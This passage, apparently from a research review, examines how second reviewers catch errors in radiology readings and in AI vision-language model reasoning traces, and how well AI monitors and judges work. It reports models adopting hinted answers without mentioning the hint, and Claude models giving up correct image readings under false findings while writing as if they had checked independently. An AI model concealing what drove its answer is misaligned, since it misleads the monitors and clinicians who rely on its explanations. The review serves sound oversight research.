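The example from a reasoning-trained model is nearly the reverse. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked through a problem about a circle and reached 2√3, the correct answer. It then wrote that the professor had chosen 6, repeated the calculation, got 2√3 again and finally gave 6 as its answer. A monitor looking for the professor's influence can find it easily because the model mentioned the professor's choice in its reasoning.

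Traces like this are harder to classify for a monitor asked only "image or text?", because most of the trace is careful geometry about points and angles in the diagram, and the hint takes up only a few lines. Longer, more fluent traces surround the hint with more correct-looking statements about the diagram, but the quality of the geometry doesn't show what determined the final answer.

#### Whether the monitor had the image

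It is unclear how closely this monitor resembled a text-only reviewer. Its instructions, given in the paper's appendix, contain the problem and the trace, plus the hint for the first task, but do not specify whether it also received the diagram. The monitor was a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, so it could have used one. In the 55° example, it also reported that the model had misidentified a pair of angles. Confirming this would require the diagram, although the monitor could have inferred it from the failed calculation.

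If the monitor was given the diagrams, a reviewer without them would probably do worse on the image-or-text question, and the experiment would show that fluent reasoning can mislead even a monitor that can check the diagrams. If the monitor was given only the text, the results apply directly to text-only reviewers.

The researchers also put the hints inside the picture. Most were about as influential and as easy to detect as they had been in text. The reward hint, which had been too weak to study as text, changed the models' answers when it was in the picture. A text-only reviewer who has the user's message can read a hint written there, but would not know about one in the picture unless the model mentioned it.

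#### Reading the reasoning or only the answer

A reviewer who sees only the final answer has even less to work with than one who sees the full trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models text-only questions with misleading hints, then searched both the reasoning and the answer shown to the user for words related to the hint. The models gave the hinted answer in 10,506 cases.

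| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models varied widely. The share of cases with hint words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Some of the search words, such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", were broad and could appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. The results for hints from a professor are more convincing because their search words were more distinctive and included "professor" and "expert". For those hints, the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 38.7% of cases and in neither place in 2.4%. Young also counted every answer that matched a hint as influenced by it, including any that the model would have given anyway, so some of the 11.8% may have had no influence to report.

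### Early commitment to an answer

A long trace can read as if the model keeps returning to the image and revising its view. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether this happens in 18 vision-language models. They cut each trace off after every step and measured the probability the model gave each answer at that point. They defined the point of commitment as the earliest step after which the model's most probable answer never changed.

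Models often committed to an answer, meaning that it no longer changed, before writing any reasoning or within the first few steps. When the researchers let models write at any length, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct committed after an average of 1.30 steps on problems that it got right, and the version trained for reasoning took 4.78. Early commitment was not a sign of a correct answer. InternVL3.5-8B, a reasoning-trained model, averaged 2.00 steps for right answers and 2.31 for wrong ones.

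This doesn't mean that the reasoning was useless. On the maths problems contained wholly in an image, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B would have answered 108 of 436 correctly without any reasoning, and it answered 254 correctly with it. The researchers summarise such changes as:

net gain = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers overturned

Reasoning helped this model more when the same problems came with a full written description as well as the diagram. With the description, reasoning corrected 60% of the wrong answers and overturned 4% of the right ones, a net gain of 0.56. Without it, reasoning corrected 49% and overturned 15%, a net gain of about 0.35.

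One likely reason is that later steps build on the first description of the image. Uppaal and colleagues warn that an error in a perception step can spread through later reasoning. In the examples that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues examined, some models misread the diagram at the start and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. Others read it correctly but applied the wrong rule, an error that a text-only reviewer would have a better chance of noticing.

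The problem with the crossing lines shows the first pattern. Before writing anything, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured 50°, the correct answer. By the end of its first step, which only restated the problem, it had switched to 130°, and never switched back. Near the end of the trace, the model checked its answer, but only by confirming that 130° was one of the options.

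## How often a second reader with the evidence catches the error

Anyone who opened the diagram of the crossing lines could see that 130° was wrong, but people overlook errors even when they have the image. A *second reader* re-examines the source evidence after a first reader has reported on it. Radiologists have studied second readings since the 1940s, when a test of X-ray screening for tuberculosis found that results varied more between readers than between the four types of film. The researchers recommended that at least two people read every film independently.

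### Ways of reading an image twice

Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, distinguish several forms of double reading.

| Form | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent reading | The second reader sees the images but not the first report. In screening, a finding often counts if either reader reports it |
| Joint reading | Two readers look at the images together and agree on one report |
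| Reading with the first report | The second reader has both the images and the report, and confirms or changes it |
| Arbitration | A third reader considers each disagreement and decides it |
| Pseudo-arbitration | A third reader examines the images without knowing what the others disagreed about, and the majority wins |

How the two readings are combined determines which errors a second reader can correct. If a finding counts whenever either reader reports it, the second reader can add a missed nodule but cannot remove a false one. Discussion and arbitration can remove false findings, but they can also remove true ones. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a first reader flagged a cancer that the two readers dismissed when they conferred.

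Experts have not settled whether the second reader should see the first report, which may draw them towards its conclusions. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that little research has examined this. Earlier European guidelines recommended hiding the first reader's decision from the second, but the latest version recommends this only for research studies.

Some programmes combine several forms of review. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that reports about 85% of England's lung screening scans. The company rechecks a random 5% of the scans that its radiologists reported as needing no action. The second reader has the images and the original report. If that reader finds a problem, the case goes to a panel whose members do not know the second reader's opinion or one another's.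 A nodule that both readers miss never reaches the panel.

### How often two readers disagree

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies, leaving out those that dealt only with mammography, screening or trainees' reports. The rate of clinically significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate came from brain-imaging specialists who rechecked 1,081 emergency head CTs. The highest came from specialists at a children's hospital who reviewed 773 cases that other hospitals had referred to them, presumably because many were difficult.

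In two Norwegian studies in the review, second readers made clinically important changes to 14% of 1,071 abdominal CT reports and 9% of 1,023 chest CT reports. The first radiologist had chosen which scans to send for a second reading, so they were probably harder than average, which would raise the rate of changes.

As with the trainees' overnight scans, most disagreements make no difference to the patient. In a study of 512 CT scans of patients with abdominal or pelvic injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but this changed care in only 2.3% of cases.

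### Discrepancy rates and catch rates

A discrepancy rate is easy to mistake for the share of errors that a second reader catches. The two have different denominators:

discrepancy rate = cases in which the readings differ ÷ all cases

catch rate = first reader's errors that the second reader corrects ÷ all the first reader's errors

Two hospitals can have the same discrepancy rate but different catch rates. Suppose each rechecks 1,000 reports and the second reader disagrees with 40, a discrepancy rate of 4%. At the first hospital, 40 reports were wrong and the second reader corrected them all, a catch rate of 100%. At the other, 100 reports were wrong. The second reader corrected 30 of them, a catch rate of 30%, and changed 10 correct reports into wrong ones.

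Measuring a catch rate requires knowing the truth independently of the second reader's opinion. Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, compared trainees' reports on 1,250 CT scans with the consultants' final reports. They found discrepancies in 14% and clinically significant ones in 6%. They treated the final report as the truth, so the consultant was right by definition in every disagreement, and any error that both readers made counted as agreement. They acknowledge that this may have biased their results.

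Geijer and Geijer raise the same concern about studies in which a specialist was both the second reader and the standard of accuracy. A few studies had a separate check on accuracy for some cases. In one study of brain and spine imaging, the second opinion was more accurate than the first report in 84% of the checked cases. At the children's hospital, it was more accurate in 90%. In another study, second readers found overlooked injuries in 85 of 177 trauma patients, but missed injuries themselves in 14 patients.

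#### Working out how many misses a second reader recovers

Researchers can measure the benefit of a second reader more directly when they know which patients have the disease. In one study covered by the review, Quekel and colleagues tested radiologists on 100 chest X-rays, some of which showed lung cancer. A single reader found 33% of the cancers. Two independent readers found 46%, but two readers working together found only 37%.

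Of every 100 cancers, then, the first reader missed 67 and an independent second reader recovered 13 of them, or 19%. In general:

share of misses recovered = (sensitivity of two readers − sensitivity of one) ÷ (1 − sensitivity of one)

The last column of this table applies the formula to published results. For the two studies in which readers conferred, the figure is net of any cancers that one reader found but the readers dismissed after conferring.

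| Images | One reader | Two readers | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, independent readers | 33% | 46% | 19% |
| Chest X-rays, joint reading | 33% | 37% | 6% |
| Chest CT for lung nodules, independent readers | 64% | 79% | 42% |
| Breast MRI, independent readers | 80% | 91% | 55% |
| Mammograms, two readers who confer | 63.9% | 68.6% | 13% |

The mammogram figures come from *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* and the rest from the review. No second reader caught much more than half of the first reader's misses. On the chest X-rays, the two readers together found 46% of the cancers. They would have found 55% if their misses had been unrelated, so they tended to miss the same cancers.

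An independent second reader also adds false alarms. On the chest X-rays, specificity (the share of healthy people correctly called normal) fell from 92% to 87% with an independent second reader but stayed at 92% with joint reading. On breast MRI, it fell from 88% to 81%.

In breast screening, a second reader catches some cancers that the first reader missed but also recalls more women who do not have cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms from a large screening programme. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, of whom 616 had cancer. An independent second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. These counts leave out cancers that both readers missed, so they cannot show what share of the first reader's misses the second reader caught. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*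 cites an English analysis in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and of lower grade, so they may matter less on average.

A third reader can reduce both kinds of error. Hessel and colleagues, also in Geijer and Geijer's review, had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays independently and tried different ways of combining their readings. The best method, pseudo-arbitration, cut errors by 37% and raised correct interpretations by 18%, but added 19% to the cost of each error-free interpretation. The first two figures imply that about a third of the single readings contained an error. The 37% is a net reduction, so the extra readers may have corrected more errors than that and introduced some of their own.

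### A breast-screening study that counted corrections and new errors

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) published figures that separate the two in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. They confirmed each cancer with a tissue sample and counted a woman as healthy if she had no cancer after two years, so the diagnoses used to check the readers did not depend on the readers themselves.

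The first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, chosen at random. Four other radiologists then each read the mammograms of all 220 women, with boxes around the areas that the first reader had found suspicious. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add a new one. Boxes from the AI and from radiologists looked the same. Counting each breast separately, this gave 1,760 second readings.

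| First reading | Number | Right after second reading | Wrong after second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Correctly called normal | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The second readers corrected 38% of the misses and 49% of the false alarms, or 213 of the 446 errors (48%) overall. They also turned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings (5%) into errors, so the total fell by about a third, from 446 errors to 301.

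The two readers disagreed in 281 readings, a discrepancy rate of 16%. That rate would have hidden most of what happened, because it doesn't show that the second reader made the result worse in about a quarter of those disagreements, and it counts the 233 errors that the second reader left in place as agreement.

Most of the benefit came from removing false alarms. The second readers recovered 20 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, a net gain of seven. The dismissed cancers were mostly small lumps or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and the AI had flagged all 13.

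Second readers dismissed some kinds of false alarms from the AI more often than others. They dismissed 63% of those about large calcium deposits and 46% of those about tiny ones, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. A single overall rate may therefore not apply to a hospital whose AI makes a different mix of errors.

These catch rates are not estimates for ordinary screening. Sossavi and colleagues warn that having so many cancers in the set may have made readers more vigilant, and they gave readers no earlier mammograms for comparison. The rates are also approximate, because the counts fit poorly with another result in the paper. The counts imply that first readers correctly cleared 71.7% of healthy breasts, almost the same as the AI's 71.5%, although radiologists, who averaged 84.5%, did half of the first readings.

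#### Telling the second reader that an AI went first

For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the first reader was an AI or a person. They report that this raised the proportion of cases in which the second reader corrected a first reader's error (the "correction rate") from 13.6% to 19.1%.

The two percentages match 60 and 84 corrections out of 440. They can't be shares of the first reader's errors, because the second readers corrected 48% of those overall. The 440 could be the number of readings of a woman's mammograms in each group, one with the first reader's identity disclosed and one with it hidden. It could also be the approximate number of single-breast readings in each group when the AI went first. Either count includes many readings in which the first reader had made no mistake.

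The comparison is still useful because chance decided which second readers were told the first reader's identity, so the first readers probably made similar numbers of errors in both groups. Second readers who knew the identity corrected about 40% more errors. Across AI and human first readers combined, disclosure also raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42% (95% confidence interval 14% to 78%), so the extra corrections did not come from changing everything.

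The second readers were also more critical of the AI than of radiologists. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had gone first. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did), because the AI raised more false alarms. The researchers had given all the second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and readers without that information might have trusted the AI more.

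### AI models as second readers

A hospital with thousands of AI-written traces could use another vision-language model as the second reader. Researchers can plant errors in correct answers and measure how many the model catches, without waiting for biopsies.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from early 2026 as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers took correct answers to questions about images and introduced errors, such as calling a Dalmatian a Labrador or mentioning a statue that was not in the park. People then checked that each change was a real error. The judges had the image throughout.

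When a judge scored one answer at a time, it gave the altered answer the same score as the correct one for 25% to 48% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. When it saw both answers side by side, it failed to prefer the correct one in only 12% to 23% of cases. The side-by-side method is less useful to a monitor, which normally has one trace and no correct version to compare it with.

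Even the results for single answers may be too favourable. Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of qualities to grade, its score changed for 72% of the errors but also for 64% of the harmless changes. Much of the apparent detection could therefore be ordinary variation in scoring.

Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help. Sometimes a judge's written explanation identified the error but the judge did not lower the score, so a person who saw only the scores would have missed the error.

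### Testing whether a judge uses the image

Before relying on an AI second reader, a hospital would want to know that it uses the image. An obvious test, which researchers have used on models' answers, is to change the image and see whether the verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that this test can wrongly fail an AI judge that does use the image.

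Their procedure, GroundJudge, starts with a picture, such as a bar chart whose tallest bar is red, and a correct reasoning trace. The researchers change one perceptual claim in the trace to call the tallest bar blue, and keep the rest fluent so that only the image can reveal the error. They also edit a copy of the chart to make the tallest bar blue, which gives them two tests.

The first uses the original chart. The judge scores the correct trace and the altered one, and the researchers record how often the correct one scores higher. They call this the grounded-error detection rate, or GEDR:

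GEDR = P(correct trace scores higher than altered trace, with the original image)

The second test uses only the altered trace, which is false for the original chart and true for the edited one. A judge that reads both charts correctly should change its verdict. Some judges also change their verdict when nothing relevant has changed, so the researchers subtract how often this happens when they merely re-save the original image. The result is the Verdict Grounding Score, or VGS:

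VGS = P(verdict changes with the edited image) − P(verdict changes with the re-saved image)

A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of 0, and one that always reads it correctly has a VGS of 1. The researchers tested nine judges on four collections of questions. The two largest were 100 questions about charts and 104 from HallusionBench, which is designed to expose visual hallucinations.

| Judge | Charts: GEDR | Charts: VGS | HallusionBench: GEDR | HallusionBench: VGS |
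|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

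Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge, did best on both collections but missed 28% of the altered claims about charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on one collection and badly on the other. A tie counts as a failure to detect the error, so a judge can score below the 50% expected from picking a trace at random.

GEDR is closer to a catch rate than the other score, because the judge has an ordinary, unedited image. But it does not count how often a judge rejects a correct trace, so it has no equivalent of Sossavi and colleagues' 68 new errors.

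#### Why a low VGS can be a false alarm

VGS was lower than GEDR for every judge on both collections. A verdict can change only if the judge detects that the image has changed. A judge might correctly read the tallest bar as red in the original chart but miss that it is blue in the edited one. Its verdict would then stay the same, as it would if the judge had looked at neither chart.

Khanbayov and Kurban work out how much of the gap comes from such missed edits. They assume that the verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading of one detail matches the trace, that the wording does not favour either trace, and that a judge who misreads the original does not happen to see the false value. Let π₁ be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, and π₂ the share of edited ones. Then GEDR equals π₁, the verdict changes with the edited image at a rate of π₂, and so:

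π₁ − π₂ = GEDR − VGS − P(verdict changes with the re-saved image)

For LLaVA-OneVision on charts, this is 0.65 − 0.21 − 0.03, or 0.41. By this estimate, the model read 65% of the original charts correctly but only 24% of the edited ones. On the two larger collections, the typical judge responded to about half of the edits whose details it could otherwise read.

The third assumption fails for yes-or-no details, because every misreading gives the same false value. HallusionBench has yes-or-no questions, so the formula does not strictly apply there.

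Khanbayov and Kurban imagine an auditor who concludes that a judge does not use the image whenever its VGS is below 0.20. This rule could lead the auditor to discard a usable judge. Of 36 combinations of judge and collection, six had a VGS below 0.20 even though their GEDR was above 0.50, the most that guessing should achieve. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the altered claim in all 22 questions about maps of the United States, but its VGS was 0.

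In that case the judge had detected the edits. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the image changed, but the researchers had converted scores into pass-or-fail verdicts, and few scores crossed the passing threshold. A low VGS can therefore also result from how an auditor turns scores into verdicts.

Four of the six false alarms are less certain. Their GEDR was between 0.51 and 0.58, and one judge reached 0.64 on the map questions without any image, so wording or luck could explain results in that range. Llama-3.2-Vision's perfect score and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.71 on HallusionBench are more convincing. The researchers recommend always reporting GEDR beside VGS, which requires no extra images.

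### Writing down the evidence before judging

An AI second reader may have to check dozens of images instead of one. An agent that shops or looks up information online can produce up to 50 steps of screenshots, and its final answer may depend on a detail in one of them. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to check such answers.

In one example, a user asked what the health website WebMD said about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognised it as a real medical condition. The agent's screenshots showed only a page of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen.

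Their judge works in three steps:

1. It goes through the screenshots and writes down the visible text and relevant visual details.
2. It matches each claim in the agent's answer, and each fact the agent needed to check, to items on that list.
3. It decides whether the listed evidence supports them.

Nam and colleagues compared this method with giving the same judge model the same sets of screenshots directly. When the judge wrote down the evidence first, its verdicts agreed with people's 89% to 97% of the time, depending on how many steps the agent had taken. With the images alone or with text extracted from earlier screenshots, agreement was 58% to 72%.

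As with two radiologists, agreement between the judge and people doesn't measure how many errors the judge catches. The researchers had three people recheck 27 of the Gemini agent answers that the judge had flagged as lacking evidence. All three agreed with the judge on 25. This shows that the judge's flags were usually right, but not how many unsupported answers it missed.

The method can also lose evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge had not written down the relevant visual detail. In the later steps, the judge worked only from its written list, so it could not confirm the answer.

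### Why these rates do not apply to a text-only reviewer

All the catch rates above come from readers who had the images. Khanbayov and Kurban also gave five of their judges only the text, and detection ranged from 0% to 64% across the four collections. No result was reliably above 50%, so the judges may have been guessing.

Suppose a hospital's AI reports that a mammogram shows nothing suspicious, and the hospital's records state that a second reviewer approved the report. If the reviewer was a radiologist who opened the mammogram, Sossavi and colleagues' results suggest very roughly a 38% chance that they would have corrected a missed cancer. If the reviewer was a language model that received only the report, its approval provides almost no evidence about whether the AI missed a cancer. A monitor that relies on such a record therefore needs information about what the second reviewer had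 access to.

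## How reviewers anchor on the first account

The second reader of a mammogram has often seen the first reader's report. If the first reader called the mammogram normal, the second may search less carefully or dismiss a faint doubt. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, or staying too close to the first account one receives.

### Repeating an earlier report's mistake

Suppose last year's report described a shadow in the right lung as an old scar. The shadow has since grown and is a tumour, but this year's radiologist reads the report, sees a shadow in the same place and writes "unchanged scar". Radiologists call this "satisfaction of report" or an "alliterative error". Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) define it in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* as accepting an earlier report without reassessing the case independently.

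Kim and Mansfield attributed about 6% of the errors in their collection of delayed diagnoses to satisfaction of report. The true share is hard to establish because two radiologists can miss the same nodule independently, and the finished report rarely shows whether the first influenced the second. In *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology* (2018), Haygood, Mullins and colleagues watched five radiologists at a cancer centre write 62 reports. The radiologists cited only one of the 104 earlier radiology reports they opened, but 59% of the earlier images. An auditor who saw only the finished reports would have concluded that these radiologists almost never read earlier reports.

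Earlier reports can also help. Haygood and colleagues summarise research from the 1990s by Kevin Berbaum and others, who found that old images and old reports both helped radiologists reach more specific conclusions and made them more confident, though the images helped more. Radiologists used the old reports mainly for the patient's history or the previous radiologist's opinion. An old X-ray lets a radiologist check whether a shadow has grown without relying on a colleague's description of it.

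### Wrong advice from an AI

The best-known radiology experiment on automation bias, or deferring to a machine, is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

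| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the 80% includes any help from correct advice, and the drop to 20% overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with reading alone. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can differ only in how suspicious a finding looks.

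Experience gave some protection here, but it has not always done so. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best.

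In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

| AI's mistake | Cases | Measure | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
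| Missed a cancer | 14 | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Raised a false alarm | 14 | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

The AI's misses made the readers less accurate, but its false alarms did not. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI. Only two did with it, although the AI marked three places on the images. The marks carried suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

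In both rows of the table, the readers called fewer mammograms suspicious the second time. A general reluctance to flag mammograms in the second round could explain part of both changes. Eye tracking offers limited support for the idea that the AI made readers search less. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation in a 25-second reading.

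Studies of this kind show that a wrong suggestion can change what an experienced reader reports. But in the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

### Why radiologists sometimes overrule a wrong AI

In Sossavi and colleagues' breast-screening experiment, second readers were more likely to correct an AI's mistakes than a radiologist's. Radiologists also discounted the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial of about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that they called back 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged but 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

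The difference from Dratsch and colleagues' result may be partly due to how much readers already trusted the AI. Dratsch and colleagues' readers had just seen the AI get ten mammograms right, whereas Sossavi and colleagues' readers had read a summary of their AI's common mistakes. Neither team varied this preparation, so their results can't show how much it mattered. Warnings are also not always enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

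Knowing the source seems to have a smaller or less consistent effect. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had. But in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, telling second readers who or what had read first increased corrections. Knowing the source can't explain all of the second readers' scepticism, because six of the 13 correctly flagged cancers they dismissed were in cases where they did not know that the flag came from an AI.

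The type of error explains more. A false alarm marked by a box on the image shows the second reader where to check, but nothing prompts them to look at the site of a missed cancer. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections of AI mistakes mainly to false alarms, and Taib and colleagues' readers also resisted false alarms much better than misses.

But radiologists sometimes accept false alarms. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers often followed the AI when it suggested too high a category, significantly more than very experienced readers did. A category may be harder to check than a box because it doesn't show which part of the image looked suspicious.

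An experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology gives some support to the idea that reviewers anchor on the first account. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested category, then with the category and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before making their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered suggestions without a heatmap and 17.8% with one.

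However, the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the same cases. In a separate opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### Editing a report that an AI drafted

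An AI-drafted report gives the radiologist a complete first account to edit. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues had one qualified radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans. For some scans, the three readers edited a standard template that describes a normal chest, and for others they edited a draft that GPT-4 had produced from the original report. The researchers had GPT-4 add one to three errors to half of the drafts.

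The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An independent radiologist then found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in finished reports that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the others, or roughly 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful effect. The radiologist also counted planted errors together with all others, so the averages don't show how many of the planted ones survived.

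The template was a misleading first account too. For a patient with fluid around the lungs, it began with a sentence saying there was none, so the experiment compared two texts that both needed correcting. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which would have helped readers notice an invented finding but not a missing one.

Later studies have used real AI drafts. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) describes a Northwestern University study in which radiologists used AI drafts for X-rays in everyday practice and worked faster without a loss in report quality. Because researchers can't plant errors in real patients' reports, this kind of study is poorly suited to measuring how often a radiologist accepts a false sentence.

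Real AI drafts contain errors that a reviewer could accept. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) covers a large study of chest X-ray reports in which evaluators judged that something was missing in 18.5% of their ratings of AI-written reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' own reports. The AI drafts were about as reliable as a colleague's report, but omissions are the kind of error that Taib and colleagues' readers handled worst.

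When the AI is usually right, its influence can greatly improve accuracy. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested diagnoses from the written findings of brain scans. Radiologists' diagnoses changed in 25.6% of cases, and about four in five changes were correct. The reported counts imply that accuracy rose from 77.2% to 93.2%, but also that the radiologists got wrong about 6% of the diagnoses they would have got right alone.

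### AI models that give up a correct answer

AI reviewers can also abandon their own reading of an image. Roy and colleagues gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after the researchers introduced a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one version the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to use, and in the other it was a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist.

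The table counts only questions that the model had answered correctly at first.

| Model | Questions | Changed to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Changed to the wrong answer after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

The models may have trusted a radiologist more than a tool, but Roy and colleagues point out that the two versions differed in other ways. The radiologist's sentence was part of the user's message, so the models may have been deferring to the user. They also couldn't avoid reading it, whereas Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases. In the other eight, it changed its answer 37.5% of the time. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but every model changed more answers after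 the radiologist's sentence than after the tool's output.

In ten of eleven combinations of model and condition, a judge model found no mention of a disagreement in the models' explanations for their changed answers. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm kept their normal curve. After the false finding, it wrote that the curve was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone who read only the second explanation would think the model had independently checked the image and confirmed the radiologist's opinion.

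### Describing the image before reading the text

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested whether a model resists false text better if it describes the image first. They used 499 pictures of strange scenes and 499 ordinary photos. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer and several sentences to accompany it, some true, some false and some irrelevant.

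For the strange pictures, the false sentence described what people would normally expect. Suppose a picture shows a snowman on a tropical beach and the question is what it is standing on. The false sentence might describe a snowman in a snowy garden. (This example is invented.)

Their procedure has two steps:

1. A "witness" receives the image and the question but not the accompanying sentence. It describes what it sees and how confident it is.
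2. An "arbiter", which is the same model in a separate call, receives the question, the sentence and the witness's description, but not the image. It then gives the final answer.

Under its instructions, the arbiter should prefer the description if it contradicts the sentence and the witness's confidence is above 0.7. If the confidence is below 0.4, or the witness reports that the relevant detail is not visible, the arbiter may rely on the sentence or on general knowledge. Otherwise, it should weigh both but lean toward the description.

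The researchers compared this with giving the model everything at once, and with using the witness's description as the answer. They also tried a version of the two-step procedure in which the witness could read the false sentence. These are the accuracies on the 499 strange pictures with false text:

| Model | Image and text together | Description alone | Two steps, witness sees the text | Two steps, witness does not see the text |
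|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
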